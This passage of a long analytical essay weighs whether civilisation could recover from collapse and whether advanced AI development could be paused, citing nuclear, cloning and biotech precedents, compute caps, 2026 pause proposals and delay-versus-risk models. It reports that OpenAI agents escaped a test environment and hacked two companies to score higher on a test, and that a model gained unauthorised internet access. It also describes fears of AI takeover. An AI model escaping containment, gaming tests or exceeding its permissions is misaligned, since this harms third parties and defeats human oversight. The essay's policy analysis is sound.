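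Survivors would also have books, seed banks, scrap metal and machines to copy, which the first farmers lacked. But people have already used up the most accessible fossil fuels. Long Now Foundation's *How Hard Would It Be to Restart Civilization from Scratch* summarizes the view of Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding technology. He thinks a society could perhaps industrialize without fossil fuels, by burning wood and generating renewable electricity, but that it would be extremely difficult and require a small population.

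Weighing these factors, Rodriguez estimated that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions, and that the chance of eventual recovery was between 97 and 99.99 percent. The high probability depends on a simple calculation of whether people would survive long enough to rebuild. Rodriguez used the length of time the genus *Homo* has survived to estimate that natural threats have a one in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year. The calculation leaves out the possibility that people survive but never industrialize again. Rodriguez later warned that parts of the draft were probably wrong, and came to consider permanent stagnation more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder.

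*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) presents a newer model, which assumes much faster recovery. It simulates ten possible civilizations over 1,000 years. After each collapse, a civilization stays dormant for a fixed period and then restarts with part of its original resources. Depending on the scenario, it is active 38 to 100 percent of the time. The results depend most on how fast a civilization uses up its resources and what share of them it recovers. But the dormant periods of zero to about 100 years are assumed, not based on historical evidence, so the model cannot show how long a real recovery would take. Vinge's 2007 judgment that "we know almost nothing about such cycles" still holds.

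Even the shortest of Rodriguez's estimates for a full recovery would last the whole century to 2126, so the chance of a collapse that deep matters more for this period than the length of the recovery. The forecasts of deaths from war and disease do not estimate that chance. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people, about as many as were alive in the early 2010s, and many of them would know how to run a power station or a chip factory. Recovery might resemble the years after 1945, when West Germany and Japan regained their prewar output in roughly a decade, though they had help from an intact American economy.

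## Whether people could stop it on purpose

Unlike a disaster, a deliberate stop would leave the chips and laboratories in place, so everyone able to build advanced AI would have to keep choosing not to. Chalmers calls obstacles of this kind "motivational defeaters" and considers them the most likely to prevent a singularity. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls such a choice "capability restraint" and says the safe development of advanced AI depends on it, along with safety research and risk evaluation. Several writers on the singularity have thought a deliberate stop could never work.

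### The argument that nobody can stop

Vinge argued in 1993 that progress would continue even if every government understood and feared the danger. Each advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage, so a law forbidding an advance only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

Bostrom's more general technological completion conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. This implies that if superintelligent machines are possible, somebody will build them one day. But the conjecture gives no dates, so a 200-year ban would not contradict it. Vinge's argument is more relevant to the next 100 years because it concerns competition, which affects how soon things happen.

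Chalmers heard the same reasoning when he discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. When someone asked whether the United States might try to prevent a singularity because of the risks, the consensus was that it would not, since stopping would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by continuing no matter what the other does, so both continue even though both would prefer that they both stop. AI might be safer if everyone slowed down together, but a company or country that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals.

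Whether the race has this structure depends on what the players believe about the danger. A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives the example of a company that thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it builds the most advanced AI itself, and a 60 percent chance if a less careful competitor does. If it stopped alone, the chance of a good outcome would fall by 20 points, so the company continues, even though it sees a one in five chance of disaster.

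Now suppose that the chance of a good outcome is only 5 percent, whoever builds the machine. Each side then gains almost nothing by going first, and does best to stop if the other stops too. They still have to trust each other, but neither has a reason to cheat. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on this point when it argues that people who call the race unstoppable have not grasped that superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else. Many AI researchers reject that prediction, and as long as governments reject it too, the first example describes their situation better.

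The inevitability argument therefore assumes that the people in charge will keep seeing AI as more of an opportunity than a threat. An accident or new evidence could change their minds. This is a good reason to take Chalmers's judgment seriously, because growing fear of AI makes a ban more likely but not a shortage of chips or money.

### Technologies that people have held back

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that governments slow technology down all the time. The United States strictly regulates new drugs, nuclear power and housing construction, and every state requires hairdressers to pass an exam. Most such rules apply within one country and give foreign rivals little advantage, so they don't test Vinge's argument. Four other cases come closer to testing it.

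**Nuclear weapons.** The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons went better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s, but only nine have them today, 56 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

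The treaty has worked partly because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The necessary isotope makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium but typically about 90 percent of the uranium in a weapon. Raising the share takes a large plant, which inspectors can visit to measure samples. Many countries also had an ally's protection and saw little need for bombs of their own.

Like nuclear weapons, AI has military value and depends on something scarce. The most advanced chips come from even fewer places than enriched uranium does. But unlike a stored bomb, each improvement in AI can earn companies money. A ban on superintelligence would also have to keep anyone from building the first one, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of a weapon that already existed.

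Human cloning is the best counterexample to the claim that banning a technology only lets somebody else develop it first. In 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody is known to have cloned one in the 29 years since, although Chinese researchers reported cloning monkeys in 2018.

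Human cloning resembles AI research in that the methods are public and skilled people in many countries could attempt it. But people have less reason to pursue cloning, because few want a cloned child, early attempts would probably harm the baby, and a country that allowed it would gain no power over its rivals. Even so, one determined person can break a strong norm. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

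**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, in case a modified germ escaped. As far as anyone knows, the others complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. Genetically engineered insulin reached patients in 1982.

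This is the closest match to the appeals that AI researchers made in 2026, because the people doing the work gave the warning before the technology had caused any great harm. But the biologists' field was small, depended heavily on public money and had almost no industry behind it. They also knew they wanted to use the time to design safer laboratories and weakened bacteria.

The US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Britain, France and the Soviet Union went ahead anyway, as Vinge's argument would predict, but they gained little. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months, airlines flew only 14 Concordes, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since 2003. President Trump ordered the repeal of the American ban in 2025.

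Airliners resemble advanced AI in that only a few companies can afford to develop them. But high costs did more than the ban to end supersonic travel, and passengers could reach the same places on ordinary jets. AI development would stop this way only if AI disappointed its customers, as Quiggin thinks it might, and no one would have to decide to stop it.

People can therefore hold back a technology for decades, but in these cases they did so only when they lost little by giving it up or when inspectors could control a rare material. Biologists gave up part of a very useful technology for only seven months. Since AI is also very useful, a long stop would probably have to work like nuclear controls, with inspectors controlling chips instead of uranium.

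### What a lasting stop would need

Chips are the easiest part of AI to control, because few factories can make the most advanced ones and the largest data centers draw so much electricity that their owners can't hide them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports three further chip bills: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). These measures are meant to keep the United States ahead of China. A treaty to stop AI would have to apply similar controls to both countries, and to the millions of chips that companies have already installed.

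Governments would also need to know what the chips were doing. The same chip can answer a customer's questions or help train a more capable model, and the difference is hard to see from outside the building. Uranium is easier to check because a sample shows how enriched it is. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if inspectors could reliably tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, a ban could let existing chatbots and medical AI keep running. They also suggest building kill switches into chips and preparing emergency shutdowns for data centers, as engineers do for nuclear reactors, but they admit that these measures would not be enough if a disaster came without warning.

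Even perfect control of chips would eventually fail without limits on research. Suppose a treaty caps every training run at a thousandth of the compute currently needed to build superintelligence. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed each year, the requirement would fall by a factor of 1,024 in ten years, and a run that obeys the cap would then be large enough.

If the cap is 1/R of the requirement, it lasts until the requirement has halved log₂ R times. The table shows how long that would take at four rates of algorithmic progress. The first three rates are within the range of estimates for recent years.

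| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Cap at a thousandth | Cap at a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 6 years | 13 years |
| Twofold | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.6-fold | 15 years | 29 years |
| 1.1-fold | 72 years | 145 years |

Making the cap a thousand times stricter only doubles how long it lasts, while slowing algorithmic progress from twofold to 1.1-fold a year makes it last seven times as long. A cap would itself slow research somewhat by limiting experiments. To slow it as much as in the bottom row, governments would probably have to restrict the research directly, including what people may publish and what they may ask AI systems to work on. That is harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because ideas don't have to be made in a factory and can be emailed across borders.

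A strict cap is also hard to enforce. In about two months, a hundred H100 chips running at full speed could perform a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Inspectors enforcing a cap at that level would have to find individual rooms of chips, while a looser cap would let them concentrate on large data centers.

A deliberate halt would have to include both the United States and China. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, estimates that the leading American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese companies could therefore take the lead within about a year if American companies alone stopped.

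Amodei has ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Countries would give up less under such a limit than under a ban, but it would only postpone a singularity.

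Any agreement would also have to survive changes of government and new rivals. If it had a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years and a 13 percent chance of lasting 100. For an even chance of lasting a century, the yearly risk would have to average no more than about 0.7 percent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than 50 years, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

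### From a petition to a six-week delay

In 2026 the companies building the most advanced AI began to ask for a slowdown themselves. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development, which Axios describes as a first for a leading lab. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years, and that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw "zero chance" of a slowdown. He says in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that Elon Musk would never slow down, even if China were not a factor.

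The idea then gained more support after an accident. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

A week later, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading laboratories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers. The number of signatures later reached 1,386.

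The statement did not yet ask any company to slow down, and its supporters had a modest slowdown in mind. Dean Ball, a signer quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, expected the slowdown to be temporary, with progress still much faster than it was at the time.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning. On 12 September Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

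The evidence does not fully support the first reason, because part of the acceleration at OpenAI may have come from clearing a backlog of human research. But Amodei's case for slowing down does not depend entirely on that reason. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He believed that with the models of 2026, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

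His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes the same-day replies. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, contrary to what Giansiracusa had expected. Altman agreed that AI companies needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know they really wanted favorable regulation or were trying to influence the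 election.

The White House rejected the proposed slowdown. On 13 September Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy of containment, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Trump and Chinese state media both treated a slowdown as a trick that would help the other side. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that significant global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident.

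The US and Chinese governments did take a small step later that month, when Xi Jinping visited the United States and they moved to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

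On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

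The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports growing calls for new restrictions on AI. The election made regulation more likely, but it did not make a halt to AI development achievable, because a law still needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

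In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, which is how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

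### How much time the measures buy

Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a research group that models the future of AI, estimated how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

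The figure is so low because researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models while the training run waits, and the run can use those improvements when it starts. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training a generation of models and would have turned to other work for six weeks anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

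A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier milestones.

| Length of the wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
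|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Researchers lose little during each wait, because they can use the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. That model also assumes that AI can soon automate AI research. If that takes decades, a wait of two months per AI model would matter even less to the final date.

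None of these measures would provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland thinks even that would be far too short and that many years of slowdown are necessary. The American lead over China is too small to allow this without an agreement. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China raced ahead anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

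In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that a panel of professional forecasters at the Swift Centre gave a 19 percent chance that a deliberate slowdown, whether voluntary or required by law, would delay by a year or more the arrival of AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual work. From their answers, Oscar calculated a median delay of about four months and a mean of about eight. The mean is higher because the forecasters saw a small chance of a long delay.

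Some forecasters thought that the measures already taken might add up to a month of delay. They disagreed about longer delays mostly because they disagreed about how quickly China would catch up and how likely an agreement with China was. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two ranged from 17 to 80 percent. They also thought that industry-wide coordination might require government action, and that an AI-caused catastrophe would make such action more likely.

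A delay of a year or two hardly matters in itself for a forecast that runs to 2076 or 2126. It could matter indirectly if it gave governments time to agree on something longer, and Oscar thinks the forecasters may have underrated that possibility. The events of 2026 are weak evidence either way about a stop lasting decades, because the companies only proposed to slow down.

### Who should set the pace

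Another objection to the companies' plans is that companies should not decide how fast AI develops. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's worries are sincere but argues that Anthropic's commercial ambitions come first. The company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares, and it did not delay the sale. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

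Karpf's main example is the outside evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors, and a bank that ignores them faces heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and one who earns as much will probably depend on money from the company's own backers. Karpf compares the likely result to the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the energy company's fraud.

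This objection applies to the White House accord even more than to Amodei's plan, because the accord leaves companies to police themselves. The objection is weaker against the law Amodei outlined in November, which would require outside evaluators and let the government block both a model's release and its use inside the company. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

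Lifland supports giving the government the power to block AI models, although he expects bitter disputes over its decisions because nobody can yet reliably measure the risk of a new model. He considers this better than trusting companies to weigh the dangers of their own products against the benefits. A government could also misjudge the risk, but it can impose the same limit on every company in the country at once. That would remove one of the main reasons companies give for not slowing down alone.

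## Whether slowing technology lowers or raises the danger

Most proposals to slow AI assume that a later arrival would be safer. Some writers think it would be more dangerous, because the world is already dangerous and a slowdown could leave the work to less careful people. This dispute is much older than the AI systems of 2026 and was originally about a wider range of technologies.

### Joy's proposal and two replies

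In an April 2000 essay in Wired, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for relinquishment, which means giving up the development of a dangerous technology. The essay covered genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule) and robotics. Joy thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030. Making a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities, but he feared that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the newer technologies. Their products might also copy themselves, so one accident or attack could spread without limit.

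Joy considered defenses but rejected them. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that such a system could attack the biosphere itself, and that shields against the other technologies would be at least as dangerous as those technologies. He wrote that the only realistic choice left was to limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

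Joy took the ban on biological weapons as his model. The United States gave them up without waiting for other countries, reasoning that they were hard to create but easy for others to copy, and an international convention followed in 1972. Joy admitted that inspectors would find it much harder to check technologies with large commercial markets. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, and a code of ethics under which scientists would report forbidden work even if they suffered greatly for it.

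This precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. American restraint may have kept dangerous designs from spreading, but it did not stop the Soviet program.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared many of Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. He argued that banning a whole field would drive it underground, where ethics and regulation could not reach it. Terrorists would be left with "a monopoly on deadly expertise", while the people who would have built defenses would have stopped work. He also thought nobody could separate the good parts of technology from the bad, since medicine depends on chemistry, computing and many other fields.

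Kurzweil did accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment. For example, nanotechnologists could agree never to build machines that copy themselves in the natural environment, or could design machines that must fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server. He and Joy therefore disagreed mainly about how much technology to give up.

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defenses can keep up, estimating their damage at much less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of computers. The example shows that defenders can learn quickly from repeated small attacks, but it is weak evidence about dangers where the first large failure might leave no chance to recover.

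The futurist Jamais Cascio, who debated Joy in 2000, favored openness over control. Cascio (2004) argued in *Open the Future* that people who want to do harm will get dangerous technologies anyway, so everyone else should be able to study those technologies too. Millions of people would find flaws faster than a government agency, as happens with open-source software. This works best when a repair is quick and cheap. Programmers can fix a flaw in a day and send the correction everywhere, but a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, while the germ's design could spread as fast as software.

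### More time for safety research

The main reason to slow AI down is that safety research, testing and lawmaking take time, and a mistake may be permanent. Engineers usually learn from failures. After some of the first jet airliners broke up in flight, investigators found metal fatigue, and later aircraft were safer. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would get no second attempt with superintelligence, because a machine that had the wrong goals and could outwit everyone would not let people correct it.

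They think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds such a machine, and they propose a global ban with no end date. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that they still seem to favor building one eventually, after a very long delay in which genetically engineered geniuses might work out how to do it safely.

The forum post *AI pause can be the best course of action* argues that a pause can make sense even if the chance of ruin is only 5 percent. The value of the delay then depends on how much people learn during it.

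Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn most once the dangerous system exists. Until then, they have to work with weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Afterward, they can test the system directly under restrictions and use its abilities to help with the work. He imagines very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to the threshold and pause there before full deployment.

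Katja Grace, who led several of the large surveys of AI researchers, argues against waiting for that moment in *AI pause the case for ASAP*, a post from mid-2026. She writes that nobody can stop an industry at the exact second it becomes dangerous, and that by the time people are sure a model is dangerous, it is very late to start a pause. She also thinks an early pause would make later ones easier, because the mechanisms for pausing would already exist and people who now think a pause is impossible would have seen one happen.

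Some readers doubted this. One pointed to the COVID-19 lockdowns, which may have left the public less willing to accept such measures again. Others said a country that paused alone would waste its lead if the current danger was low. A reply to the post about 5 percent risk describes a related failure, in which campaigners demand a pause, companies release the next few models anyway, nothing terrible happens, and nobody listens when a truly dangerous model appears.

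The evidence from 2026 is limited. OpenAI's second pause came a month after its first, which fits Grace's view, but a new incident prompted it. Her argument about timing is stronger than her argument about habit. Bostrom's plan depends on recognizing the threshold and being able to stop there, and a company or government that hasn't prepared may be unable to do either.

### State risk, step risk and the best delay

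Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes two kinds of danger. A state risk grows with the time spent in a condition, such as a world with nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from making a transition, and waiting does not by itself change it. A family living below an unstable slope faces a state risk for as long as it stays. If the only way out is across a flooded river, the crossing is a step risk. The family has reason to wait only if the water is falling or it is building a better boat.

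A small model shows how the two kinds of risk combine. Let p₀ be the chance that the transition to superintelligence ends in disaster if it happens today. Preparation shrinks that chance at a rate r, and all other dangers together add a constant yearly risk m. Suppose that a successful transition removes those other dangers and that any disaster is final. After a delay of t years, the chance of coming through everything is

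S(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance of surviving the transition. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m + r)/m].

The table shows the chance of survival for two levels of other danger, assuming that p₀ is 20 percent and that preparation removes about 10 percent of the remaining danger each year.

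| Delay in years | Other dangers at 0.2% a year | Other dangers at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| 8 | 89.6% | **84.0%** |
| 23 | **93.6%** | 77.9% |
| 50 | 90.4% | 60.6% |
| 100 | 81.9% | 36.8% |

The chance of survival is highest with a delay of about 23 years if the other dangers amount to 0.2 percent a year, and with a delay of about eight years if they amount to 1 percent. At 1 percent, a delay of more than about 19 years makes survival less likely than no delay at all.

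If people learn nothing while they wait, r is zero, the chance of survival falls with each year of delay, and not delaying is best. With a starting danger of 20 percent, waiting helps only if r is more than four times m. Preparation would have to remove more than 0.8 percent of the danger each year in the safer world and more than 4 percent in the more dangerous one.

The lower value of m is easier to defend. Forecasts of large nuclear wars and engineered pandemics are mostly a few tenths of a percent a year or less. The model also treats every disaster as final, whereas most of these would leave survivors who could rebuild. A figure near 1 percent would be more plausible if AI just short of superintelligence made such wars and pandemics much more likely. Bostrom thinks that if the death rate changes sharply around that time, it will probably rise, which is one of his reasons for keeping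 the final pause short.

### Careless rivals

The model so far has only one developer. In reality, a careless rival might get there first while the careful developer waits. Suppose that each year of waiting brings a fixed chance of this, and that the rival's transition ends in disaster with probability q. The best delay now comes when the careful developer's own risk has fallen to

(m + λq)/(m + λ + r),

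where λ is the yearly chance of losing the race. The table uses the safer world, with m at 0.2 percent.

| Yearly chance that the rival finishes first | Best delay if the rival's risk is 20% | Best delay if it is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 years | 23 years |
| 2% | 14 years | 9 years |
| 5% | 9 years | 3 years |
| 10% | 6 years | none |

A rival that has made no preparations and has a 20 percent risk is no worse than the careful developer was at the start, but it can still cut the best delay from 23 years to six. If the rival used all the safety research done in the meantime, its risk would fall as fast as the careful developer's, and the best delay would return to 23 years. Sharing safety research with competitors, or even with hostile countries, can therefore make a long delay worthwhile again.

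A developer that pauses alone can also wait only as long as its lead lasts. With a one-year lead, the delay raises the chance of survival from 80 percent to just under 82 percent. Bostrom still considers this kind of pause relatively attractive, because it needs no new system of control and ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

A joint pause is meant to keep any rival from continuing while others stop. Bostrom fears that some would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries, as Kurzweil had warned in 2000. He also fears that an exemption for national security would move the work into the military, with less outside scrutiny. Cascio thought that no country would risk falling behind, whatever treaties it had signed. These are reasons to doubt that a treaty would bring the yearly chance of losing the race close to zero, but not reasons to think it would make the race more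 dangerous, unless the secret programs were much more careless than today's companies.

### Progress saved up during a pause

A pause can also make later progress more sudden, because it can create an overhang, a stock of unused resources such as chips that lets progress jump when the pause ends. Suppose a treaty stops large training runs for ten years but leaves everything else alone. If computing power per dollar keeps growing 49 percent a year, the same budget will then buy 54 times as much. If algorithms also keep improving threefold a year, the first run after the pause will be equivalent to one with about three million times the computation of the last run before it, on the same budget. At the recent combined pace of 15-fold a year, that is five and a half years of progress in one step.

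The world would still be about four and a half years behind where it would have been without the pause. But people would have had no chance to get used to the weaker systems in between, or to learn from their failures. Bostrom adds an extreme case in which the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware and no government can control who builds it.

OpenAI may already have produced a small overhang by accident, if gw is right that its sudden progress in pretraining in 2026 came from a backlog of research and computing power.

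The size of an overhang depends on what the pause covers. If it covered only training, companies would order fewer chips but would still need many to serve customers. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would also cover computing infrastructure and research on algorithms, so little unused computing power or algorithmic progress would accumulate. But a broader ban is harder to enforce and gives up more of the benefits of computing.

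### Growth and the time of perils

The most developed argument that slowing down is dangerous comes from economics. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2019) studied existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss, in a growing economy. He concluded that humanity may be in a "time of perils", rich enough to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but shorten the dangerous period.

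The later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a simpler case, in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Technology passes through each level once, so faster progress means less time at each level and less total risk. If the yearly risks over the whole future add up to X, the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−X). When X is 0.1, for example, humanity has a 90 percent chance of survival. Halving the speed of progress doubles the time spent at every level, which raises X to 0.2 and lowers the chance of survival to 82 percent.

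Stopping altogether would be worse, because the current level of risk would continue forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in disaster.

This helps only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe, which they think might happen as people grow richer. With more wealth, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to people and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In one simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1 percent today, peaks around the middle of this century and then declines. The chance of long-term survival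 is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, so in this example, speeding up or delaying technology by ten years matters far less than the policies that make risk fall.

The result is much less clear for step risks, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risks. If each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, speed makes no difference to the total risk, and the only way to avoid a technology's risk is to stop before introducing it. If introducing several technologies at once is more dangerous than introducing them one by one, going faster can raise the total. In the abstract of a further revision, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

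Critics have questioned the link between wealth and safety. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risk, objected that countries, however rich, pay for dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. According to a *Summary* of his work, Thorstad objected that the original model made consumption the source of danger, when technology is the more likely source. The later version makes risk depend on technology, which answers Thorstad's objection but not Shulman's. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an economy run by AI. If the AI's goals became fixed before anyone realized that growth was adding to the danger, perhaps nobody would act to reduce it.

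The argument is strongest against slowing all technology, which few people propose. A pause limited to superintelligence would leave vaccines, clean energy and most economic growth in place, and much of the progress against other dangers could therefore continue. The pause would give up whatever extra protection superintelligence itself would have provided, which the parameter m in the timing model already measures.

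### Deaths during the delay

Bostrom's timing paper adds a reason against delay that is separate from humanity's survival. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do.

He counts only the interests of people who are already alive. In his simplest calculation, they have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance of disaster is x, building it immediately increases expected lifespan when

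(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 percent. When he allows for waiting, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the starting danger is very high and safety research is slow. With a danger of 20 percent that shrinks by 10 percent a year, his formula gives less than a year, compared with the 23 years that give humanity its best chance of survival.

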